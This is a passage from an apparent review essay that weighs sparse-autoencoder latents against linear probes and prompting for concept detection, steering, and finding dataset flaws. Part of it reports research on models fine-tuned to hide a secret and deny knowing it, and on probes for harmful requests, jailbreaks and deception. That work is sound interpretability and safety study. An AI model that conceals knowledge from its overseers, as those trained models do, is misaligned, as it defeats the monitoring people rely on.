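Someone who already knows which concept they want has simpler alternatives to a feature catalogue. They can train a linear probe on labelled examples to detect the concept in text, or prompt a model to express it. Since late 2024, several groups have compared latents with these alternatives, and the latents have usually performed worse. Some of these results come from bad labels or badly chosen latents, which better tools could fix. Others seem to come from the latents themselves.

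### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels. The tasks include telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

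For each text they took the activation at the last token, when the model has read everything. An ordinary probe learns directly from that activation. For an SAE probe, they first converted the activation into latents and kept the k latents that best separated the two classes, measured by

$$d_i = \left|\, \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{no}} \right|$$

where the two terms are the average strength of latent i on the "yes" and "no" texts in the training data. A latent that averages 3.0 on basketball players and 0.2 on other athletes scores 2.8, and it beats a stronger latent that averages 5.0 and 4.5. They then trained a simple classifier on the chosen latents, with k set to 16 or 128. Larger values of k and L0 both helped. Width made little difference, so for this purpose an SAE with a million latents was hardly better than one with 16,000.

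Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe), a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network. With this many methods and datasets, some methods will win by luck. The researchers therefore imagined a practitioner with a "quiver of arrows", meaning a set of available methods, who picks one for each dataset by its AUC on validation data and then measures its AUC on the test data. They ran this exercise with and without SAE probes in the set. Adding SAE probes can lower the test AUC. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.87 on the test, while the best ordinary method scores 0.90 and 0.89, the practitioner picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02.

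With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activation. They hoped latents would help when good training data was scarce, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples and, in another experiment, made one class as rare as 5 per cent. The practitioner now picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average test score still didn't improve.

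They also flipped up to half of the training labels. A practitioner in this setting could not have trusted the validation data, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, which again had no advantage. In a post about the study, the two lead authors say that SAEs at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but the wins disappeared once they stopped choosing the best method by its test score.

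The choice of layer favours the ordinary probes, because all the main experiments used layer 20, where those probes did best on average. A reader commenting on Subhash and Josh's post pointed out that the model may represent some concepts cleanly only at other layers, which would hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than it would hurt a linear probe. Someone replied that this was a fair point but doubted that it would change the results much.

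### Reading the whole text

Anthropic had reported a better result for SAEs in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with SAEs trained on extra biology text. Classifiers built on SAE latents matched or slightly outperformed those built on raw activations when the test prompts were machine-written, like the training prompts. On prompts written by people, the classifiers built on raw activations did slightly better.

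Latents outperformed raw activations most clearly on prompts in unfamiliar forms. When the researchers translated the test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted them to encodings such as base64, the classifier using latents had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the one using raw activations. They presented all these results as preliminary.

Unlike the 113-dataset study, Bricken and colleagues used every token. They took each latent's maximum value across the prompt, which is called max-pooling. This suits latents because one strong firing on a dangerous phrase can be enough to classify the prompt. But they also max-pooled each number in the raw activations separately, and a single number in an activation usually has no clear meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw activations this way makes a weak baseline.

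They tried max-pooling the latents on 60 of their own datasets. SAE probes had beaten ordinary last-token probes on 2.2 per cent of datasets, and pooling raised this to 19.6 per cent. Then they gave the ordinary probe a better way to read the whole text. The new probe learns two directions, q and v, and computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

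where $x_t$ is the activation at token t. The direction q decides how much each token counts, and v measures the concept. If three tokens have values of 0, 0 and 4 along q, the third gets about 96 per cent of the weight. With this probe in the quiver, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7 per cent.

This shows how much of an apparent advantage can come from the choice of baseline, but it doesn't refute the Anthropic result. The biology data behind that result may belong to the minority of cases where SAEs win, and Kantamneni and colleagues could not check because they did not have the data. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that a learned way of weighting tokens might improve both kinds of classifier.

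### Text unlike the training data

Latents were also supposed to keep working when the style, language or subject of the text changed. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. They changed the language of the test texts in three, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three, and used existing, more extreme versions of grammar and logic tasks for the last two. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

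In one of these tasks, the classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". One latent looked ideal for this, with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French ones. The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French. Although the latent is labelled "mentions of living rooms", it seems to track something closer to the English phrase than to the concept.

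Irrelevant latents accounted for only a small part of the AUC that probes lost when the text changed. The researchers had one language model describe the eight latents in a probe and another rank them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on French sentences and by 0.052 on another task with changed text.

The Google DeepMind study that led the team to give SAEs a lower priority examined one concept in more depth. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model would have complied. The 4,046 training examples included harmful and ordinary requests. To make surface clues unreliable, the team attached jailbreaks to harmful requests and put alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other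 collections and used new kinds of jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

The linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar examples. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could, and it was nearly perfect on new examples of the familiar kinds. But it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The researchers suspected that the SAEs captured too little about conversation, because their training data was ordinary text laid out as user prompts, without any of the chat model's answers. Further training on real chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chats did no better, nor did adding the harmful requests themselves to the training data.

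Smith and colleagues suspected that the concept was too complex for a few latents, that the SAE had learned relevant concepts badly or missed them, and that some latents represented misleading patterns. One of their experiments supports the idea that the SAE missed something. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which removes the limit on the number of latents. AUC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar test examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, and the drop on unfamiliar examples was still 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, and a better choice of latents could not have recovered it.

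This is only one task, and it is unusually easy for linear probes. But Smith and colleagues also mention a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, another concept that matters for safety.

### When concepts appear in new combinations

Linear probes, too, can fail when the data changes. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that superposition makes this likely when familiar concepts appear together for the first time.

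Suppose an activation has two numbers and stores three concepts: France along (1, 0), food along (0, 1) and law along (−1, −1). The training texts are about French food, with activation (1, 1), or food law, with activation (−1, 0). A simple probe for France uses the difference between these two activations, (2, 1), as its direction. It gives 3 on French food and −2 on food law, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. A text about French law has the activation (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1). The probe gives −1, which is below the threshold, so it wrongly classifies the text as not about France.

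A method that used all three directions could do better. The smallest set of concepts that adds up to (0, −1), with only positive strengths, is France and law. Finding that set requires a search, which a linear probe cannot do, and the gap between the two methods grows with the number of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if a model has a million concepts and uses 100 at a time, a search can recover those 100 from an activation of about 920 numbers, whereas a linear method needs about 20,000. Many language models have activations of around 4,000 numbers.

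An SAE should in principle handle new combinations of concepts well, because it represents each activation as a sum of a few directions. In experiments with artificial data, though, SAEs had no consistent advantage over linear probes. To find out whether the fault was in the SAE's encoder, which decides which latents fire, or in the directions it had learned, the researchers kept the directions and replaced the encoder with a fresh search for every activation. This hardly helped. When they gave the same search the true directions, it was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, which showed that the SAE had mostly learned the wrong directions.

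If real models are similar, this is a problem for catalogues, because catalogues list these directions. A different method of learning the directions might help. With up to 500 concepts, an older, slower method reached 0.92 accuracy on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for linear probes. But it also learned poor directions when there were thousands of concepts, and even small public catalogues have 16,000 latents.

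The artificial data had superposition built in, so the experiments can't show that superposition is why SAEs fail in real models. There is also no public benchmark of ordinary text that holds back known combinations of concepts. On eight standard text datasets that don't hold back combinations, using Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy, the linear probe 95.6 and a Top-K SAE 94.6. The methods ranked in the expected order, but the differences are too small to matter much.

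### Choosing a latent by its label

In all these tests, researchers chose latents using labelled examples. Most visitors to a catalogue search the latents' labels instead, and a latent that detects a concept well can have an inaccurate label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. GPT-4o had labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for Italy would have missed it.

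*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well latents detect the concepts named in their labels, compared with methods that could learn from training examples. It took sets of 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope and used them at four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 chat models. GPT-4o mini wrote texts expressing each concept. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

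Wu and colleagues also tested steering. They gave the model ordinary instructions, pushed it towards the concept and had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

which punishes a method that does well on one point at the expense of another. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any point makes the whole score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

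| Method in AxBench | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
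| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The same SAE scored 0.695 on detection when its latents were chosen by label and 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used training examples to choose them instead, which removed most of the deficit. The low score is therefore mainly evidence about the labels, as they partly acknowledge, because Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract patterns. But 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, a method that can exploit the habits of a language model that writes test examples. Taking the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts is also very easy, and it did better than either method.

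### Choosing a latent that steers

The latent chosen using labelled examples steered slightly worse than the one chosen by its label. The linear probe steered worse than both, although it was among the best detectors. A direction that shows when a concept is present may have little effect on what the model writes.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, think this is why SAEs did so badly. They distinguish latents that mostly respond to the input from latents that mostly affect the output. A latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 fired on words like "primary", and its direction was also associated with those words. Amplifying it a little did nothing, but amplifying it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". But a latent for hair at layer 22, amplified by the right amount, made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose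 hair was a mess.

To find latents of the second kind cheaply, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify one latent. They then look at the 20 tokens that its direction should promote and take the one that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

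and the output score is the change in P caused by amplifying the latent. The latent for "primary" scored 0.000005 and the one for hair 0.81. Few latents scored highly for both input and output. High output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers, and a threshold of just 0.01 excluded about 60 per cent of a random sample of latents.

On AxBench, Arad and colleagues report steering scores for SAEs two to three times as high as the original ones. With their filter, the score at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.140 to 0.470, better than any other method that edits activations directly. However, much of that gain came from repeating the experiment. Their run without the filter scored 0.387, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judging model is inconsistent. The filter contributed more at layer 20, where the original score was 0.191, their unfiltered run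 scored 0.293 and the filter raised the score to 0.546.

The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents pass the filter, while the rival methods were scored on every concept. The filtered latents don't help a user who wants one of the excluded concepts. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the latents' labels with tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They ran the posts through Gemma 2 9B and looked for latents whose firing matched the tags. Steering with the 50 best matches was about as good on several forums as AxBench's result for LoRA. Adding the output score from Arad and colleagues improved this only modestly, and prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a latent means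 than in a product.

Part of the latents' improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also did better with simple tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. But easier concepts alone would not explain why the gap between latents and prompting in expressing the concept mostly closed. So Gemma Scope contains latents that steer well towards some familiar topics. Finding them took a large labelled dataset, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

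Readable latents do not necessarily steer well either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by label score and by steering score. The two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 65 per cent of SAE pairs, which corresponds to a pairwise rank correlation of 0.30. Selecting latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering by about half compared with selecting by the output score, but among the selected latents, steering no longer correlated with label scores.

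Combining latents does not reliably help either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that none of the selection methods it compares improves steadily as more top-ranked latents are added, because some of those latents have little effect or steer the model in the wrong direction.

### Separating a concept from its neighbours

A good entry for a known concept should also be specific to that concept. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, several of which test this. In one, they train a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated, so that it learns to rely on gender. They then switch off the latents most closely connected with gender, usually 20. If those latents represent gender and little else, the classifier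 should get better at recognising professions.

For most designs, results on this test got worse as the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Switching off more latents in the larger SAEs did not reverse the trend. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wider SAEs split a concept across so many latents that no small group of them contains it. Label scores and reconstruction both improved over the same range, so the larger SAEs would have looked better on the usual measures. Matryoshka SAEs, by contrast, generally separated concepts better as they grew.

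The benchmark mostly compares SAEs with one another, and on several of its tasks simpler methods beat all of them. The SAEs did clearly beat one baseline: a single latent was much better at detecting a known concept than a single number from the raw activation, which was right only 65 per cent of the time. This supports the original reason for building SAEs, that neurons are hard to interpret one at a time. But it doesn't show that SAEs beat a linear probe, which uses all the numbers in the activation at once.

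Newer designs have not closed that gap. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 on their own datasets. The later designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Finding faults in datasets

SAEs were more useful for finding unknown flaws in the researchers' examples of a known concept. In Anthropic's work on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons, one of the most important latents for predicting that a prompt was harmless fired on instructions about academic formatting. The machine-written training data contained many harmless prompts with such instructions. When Bricken and colleagues added similar instructions to harmful prompts, both the latent classifier and the raw-activation classifier labelled almost all of them harmless.

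They tried to build a comparable attack from the individual values in the raw activations that mattered most to that classifier. It barely worked, but this was again a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better one on their dataset of human and AI-written text, where a latent had revealed that the two kinds of text ended with different characters. They ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which exposed the same flaw in the dataset.

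Their most striking case was CoLA, a widely used set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent from Gemma Scope's widest SAE seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it didn't match the dataset's labels did look ungrammatical. The researchers asked three large language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label on 25 per cent of them. The dataset's creators had found only 13 per cent disagreement in a similar check with native speakers, so some of the differences are probably the models' mistakes.

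On the sentences that the vote counted as mislabelled, the single latent did better than a probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than an ordinary probe. All three were about equally accurate over the whole set, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Its advantage on the mislabelled ones makes sense, because a probe trained on wrong labels partly learns to repeat them, while the SAE was trained without the labels. An ordinary probe could still find many of the mislabelled sentences once the researchers knew to check where it disagreed with the labels.

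Google DeepMind's team had a similar experience before its test of harmful requests. One of the latents that best separated the harmful from the harmless examples responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final classifiers, so the linear probe that beat the SAE on unfamiliar prompts was trained on data that the SAE had helped to clean. Smith and colleagues think they could probably have found the faults by other means, given more time, but they are not sure they would have noticed them with linear probes alone.

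## What researchers have discovered with public catalogues

Google DeepMind (2024) released the first Gemma Scope in the hope that other researchers would use it on practical problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks. In December 2025 Google DeepMind credited the catalogue with enabling safety work on hallucination, secret knowledge in models, and training safer models, and linked to one study on each. The study of safer training concerns concept ablation, and Google DeepMind does not say what the catalogue contributed to it. The other two papers describe in detail how the catalogue was used, and they support Google DeepMind's claim to different degrees.

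A finding is good evidence for the tabulation strategy if nobody expected it, the catalogue led researchers to it, and a simpler method would have missed it. No finding from either of these papers, or from the other work with public dictionaries described below, clearly meets all three conditions.

### Names a model knows and names it doesn't

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked why a language model sometimes invents facts about an unfamiliar person or thing and sometimes declines to answer. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models fill in facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

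They then looked at which Gemma Scope latents fired on the last token of each name. For latent j and entity type t (player, film, city or song), they computed

$$s_{j,t} = f_{j,t}^{\,\text{unknown}} - f_{j,t}^{\,\text{known}}$$

where each f is the share of names on which the latent fires. They wanted a latent that worked for every type, so they took the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. For example, a latent that scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities loses to one that scores 0.5 on all four. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2 per cent of tokens in ordinary text. Reversing the subtraction gave them a latent for known names.

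The best latent for unknown names in the smaller model fired on "Wilson Brown", a made-up basketball player, on the film "20 Angry Men", on the song "Turquoise Submarine" and on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The best latent for known names fired on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". Separation scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9 of 26. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. On these titles, the latents for unknown names fired more often and those for known names less often.

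Next they tested whether the latents affect the model's behavior. They used the chat version of the smaller model, because its developers had trained it to decline some questions it could not answer, and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline almost every time, whatever the type of entity. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented an answer about Wilson Brown. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered its weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B, for which they used Llama Scope.

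They also found part of the mechanism in attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Some heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt and attend more to names the model knows. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to well-known names, while adding the known-name direction increased it. The model therefore seems to recognise a name first and to look up facts about it partly on that basis.

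The steering used a push about twice the length of the activation, and a push that size can disturb a model in ways that have little to do with a latent's label. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a test on a Gemma model in which three latents were amplified by 200 each. Their directions were nearly at right angles, so the combined push had a length of about 200 × √3, or 346. It ruined 58.3 per cent of the answers to control prompts, against 1.7 per cent for random directions of length 345. A latent can therefore affect a model far more than a random direction does without producing the effect its label suggests. Ferrando and colleagues compared their latents with random ones, which would not rule out this kind of general damage. But their two latents had opposite effects on refusals and on attention, as the labels predict, which general damage would be unlikely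 to produce.

Earlier work had partly anticipated the finding. Ferrando and colleagues cite research in which probes trained on a name's activations predicted how well the model could answer questions about it. Other researchers had linked a model's attention to a name with accurate answers, and had found a single direction that governs whether a model refuses harmful requests. The new results were that one latent could work for players, films, cities and songs, and that a direction learned from the base model controls when the chat model responds that it doesn't know.

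The catalogue's contribution is harder to judge. The researchers had already decided to look for recognition, and they found the latents in Gemma Scope by searching with labelled examples of known and unknown names rather than by browsing. They could have used the same examples to train a linear probe or to take the difference between the two groups' average activations. Either method might have found the direction without Gemma Scope, but their main experiments include neither.

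A less prominent result in the same paper is better evidence for catalogues. Ferrando and colleagues compared the activations of chat models just before correct and incorrect answers. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, for which another researcher had published an SAE, one latent predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73. Its example texts on Neuronpedia included one about a fire whose cause was still under investigation and one about a patient whose condition nobody had disclosed, so the latent apparently tracks information that is missing or not public. A probe with the same AUC would have had no example texts, and the researchers would have had to work out for themselves what it detected.

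### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers need to know a secret already to measure how well a method uncovers it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of the Gemma 2 9B chat model to play a game based on Taboo. Each copy had its own secret word, gave hints about it and refused to say it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

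The researchers gave each copy ten prompts and ran its replies through a layer-32 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. They averaged each latent's strength over the reply, took the strongest latents and converted them into words. In a copy whose word was "smile", the latent for that word, number 9936, fired on many tokens of the reply.

The researchers compared the SAE with the logit lens, which requires no dictionary, and with several methods that don't use the model's internals. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer and lists the tokens that score highest. The table shows how often each method found the secret word in at least one of ten attempts.

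| Method | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0 |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5 |
| Starting the reply with "My secret word is", before the game | 15 |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70 |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95 |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35 |
| SAE, one guess per attempt | 35 |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75 |
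| SAE, five guesses per attempt | 55 |

Cywiński and colleagues give two reasons why this ranking may not hold in other settings. A model hiding a harmful goal would not give hints, so guessing from them is unlikely to work outside the game. The logit lens also has an advantage when the secret is a single token, and an SAE might do better on a secret that takes a sentence to express.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), the study that Google DeepMind cites, came five months later and also tested two harder secrets. The researchers trained one model to follow an instruction given in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and another to answer as though it knew the user's gender. Both models denied knowing anything. The gender model and the word-game models were versions of Gemma 2 9B. The model with encoded instructions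 was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, for which Goodfire has released a public SAE.

A smaller language model played the auditor and tried to guess each secret, with or without extra information from inside the model. To choose which latents to show it, the researchers computed

$$\text{score}(j) = \bar{a}_j \,\log\frac{1}{d_j}$$

where $\bar{a}_j$ is the latent's average strength on the chosen tokens and $d_j$ is the share of tokens in general text on which it fires. Using natural logarithms, a latent with an average strength of 2 that fires on a tenth of all tokens scores 4.6. One with half that strength that fires on a thousandth of tokens scores 6.9, so the rarer latent ranks higher.

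On ordinary prompts, information from the SAE and the logit lens made the auditor's guesses considerably better in most settings. The same kind of information from the original models, before they learned any secret, helped little or not at all, so the signal came from the secret. Lists of tokens close to the latents' directions helped more than written descriptions of the latents. The researchers think descriptions are often too broad for such specific secrets and that their usefulness depends heavily on their quality.

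The most effective methods did not use the models' internals. The researchers began the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had the model write the user's next message. Each approach uncovered the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time, even when the prompt asked for the secret outright. Latents did worse on those prompts because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without representing it at that moment, in which case an SAE cannot detect it. Almost every method failed to uncover the secret word in this test, though starting the reply worked noticeably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

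Cywiński and colleagues also corrected an earlier draft in which methods that look inside the model had done much better at the word game. They had trained those models on little except the secret task, which biased the activations towards the secret. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, these methods' advantage shrank. The May models had trained only on the game, so the 55 per cent in the table may be too high for the same reason.

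Public catalogues enabled this research in that Cywiński and colleagues chose models that had public SAEs. The researchers had planted the secrets themselves, so finding them was not a discovery, and simpler methods found them more often than the SAEs did. The strongest argument left for the SAE is that writing the start of a model's reply for it might not work on a real deceptive model. Cywiński and colleagues call for tests on models whose secrets are harder to extract.

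### A classifier that learned the wrong cue

The gender-biased classifier that Marks brought up in his exchange with Nanda comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained and released their own SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, instead of using Gemma Scope. But people decided what to change in the model by reading about individual latents, which is how many supporters hope to use a large catalogue.

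The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so nothing in the data showed whether it should learn profession or gender. It mostly learned gender, and on a balanced test set its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time and their profession only 61.9 per cent.

To find the latents responsible, Marks and colleagues estimated how much the classifier's loss m would change if they switched off a latent of strength a:

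$$\text{effect} \approx (0 - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

If a latent fires at strength 3 and each unit of strength lowers the loss by 0.2, switching it off should raise the loss by about 0.6. To make this estimate more accurate, the researchers averaged the slope over ten points between the latent's actual strength and zero. The resulting circuit, a set of parts that together account for a behaviour, contained 67 latents.

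They then looked at the texts on which each latent fired most strongly and at the tokens it affected. They judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote words associated with women in biographies of women. After they switched these off, the classifier got the profession right 88.5 per cent of the time, and its answers matched gender 54.0 per cent of the time, close to chance. Further training on the same biased data raised the profession figure to 93.1 per cent, compared with 93.0 per cent for a classifier trained on balanced data.

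This result owed much to the catalogue. When the researchers instead chose 55 latents automatically, using balanced data that a real user would lack, accuracy on profession was the same, so their own reading of the latents worked as well as having the missing labels. They could not repeat the exercise with neurons because they could interpret hardly any of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5 per cent. A rival method that forces a classifier to rely on named concepts, and also needs no balanced data, reached 83.3 per cent.

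The researchers had built the gender cue into the data. Deleting gendered words was a simpler fix that also worked, but it requires someone to suspect gender in advance. A person reading through the 67 latents could notice a cue they had not thought of, though the experiment did not test this because the readers already knew about the gender cue.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies a similar idea during training. The researchers blocked latents related to data artefacts in ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, and its predictions improved. As a control, they blocked the same number of latents related to mortality, and predictions got worse. The benefit must therefore depend on what the latents represent, not only on how many are blocked.

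Marks and colleagues also automated the choice of what to study. They grouped texts in which Pythia-70M seemed to be doing similar things, and found a circuit for each of thousands of groups. The circuit for one group combined two mechanisms, although the texts appeared to show a single skill, continuing a sequence. For example, the model predicts "4" after seeing "A3" and then another "A". Some latents handled succession in general, while others detected the repeated "A" and copied information from the earlier "3". The circuit for another group, in which the model predicted "to", also combined two mechanisms.

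Of the findings here, these come closest to what supporters of tabulation hope for, because nobody had asked whether those groups contained more than one mechanism. But they are minor findings about a small model, and the researchers rely mostly on their own inspection of the circuits. They call evaluating such circuits an important open problem.

Neurons might have revealed the same mechanisms, but the circuits might have been much larger. When Marks and colleagues studied how the model makes a verb agree with its subject, a latent-based circuit with fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of its performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the smaller circuit also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret, and leaving out the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

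More recent work disputes the contrast. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons already give sparse circuits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines public transcoders for several model families, including those in Gemma Scope 2, and concludes that many of their latents are "neurons in disguise". If this is right, researchers could replace part of a transcoder catalogue with a list of neurons, which every open model already includes.

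### What fine-tuning changes

Gemma Scope 2 has been available for about a year. In one of the more ambitious studies to use it, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) examined what happens inside a model when developers train it further on examples of a task. Chopra trained a separate copy of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model for each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Each task had 2,000 training examples, except tool calling, which had 50.

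Chopra then ran the same texts through the model before and after training. The raw activations hardly changed direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at each layer tested. The lists of active latents changed far more, and their similarity fell to 0.557 at layer 22 of the copy trained on sentence pairs. Chopra takes this as evidence that meaning changed a lot even though the activations stayed stable.

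The drop in similarity shows that something changed, but it is a poor measure of how much and may exaggerate the change. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, because the large first number dominates, but a latent that reads only the second number switches off completely. Thresholds thus exaggerate small changes. An SAE trained on the original model may also fit the retrained one less well, a weakness that Chopra says other researchers had already observed.

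To find out what had changed, Chopra calculated the principal components of the difference between the old and new activations, which are the directions in which the activations had moved most. He nudged the original activations along each direction and counted how many latents switched on or off. For each direction with an unusually high count, he looked up the Neuronpedia labels of the ten latents that switched most often and had GPT-5.4 mini sort them into seven categories, including code, reasoning and safety.

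He claims that safety training mainly affects early layers. In the copy trained to refuse harmful requests, he counts 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while the other copies had at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7. But each unusual direction adds exactly ten latents to these totals, so the comparison is between three directions and one. His broader measure, the similarity of the latents, does not show this pattern. It was almost the same after safety training (0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22) as after training on mathematics (0.894 and 0.708).

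Chopra also reports that training disturbs latents unrelated to the task. At layer 22, code was the largest category of latents for both the copy trained on mathematics (5 of 20) and the copy trained on sentence pairs (4 of 10). These counts are small, and the categories depend on the SAE used. For tool calling at the same layer, 42.5 per cent of latents had apparently irrelevant labels in the SAE with 16,000 latents, compared with 12 per cent in the SAE with 262,000.

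Chopra used principal components to find the directions and the catalogue to name them. This is a reasonable use of a catalogue, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends something like it. But Chopra did not steer the models along these directions or switch off the named latents to see whether behaviour changed, so the names are still hypotheses. Google DeepMind's list of open problems for Gemma Scope 2 includes whether SAEs can detect traces of fine-tuning and how they compare with simple baselines on practical tasks.

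### How much use the catalogues get

Much other recent work with public catalogues examines the entries themselves. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits labels from Gemma Scope 2 by changing the language, script and wording of texts, mainly on the largest Gemma 3 model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) questions whether latents that respond strongly to reasoning really represent it. Its steering test in the 12-billion-parameter model amplifies the three latents that best pick out a set of reasoning texts.

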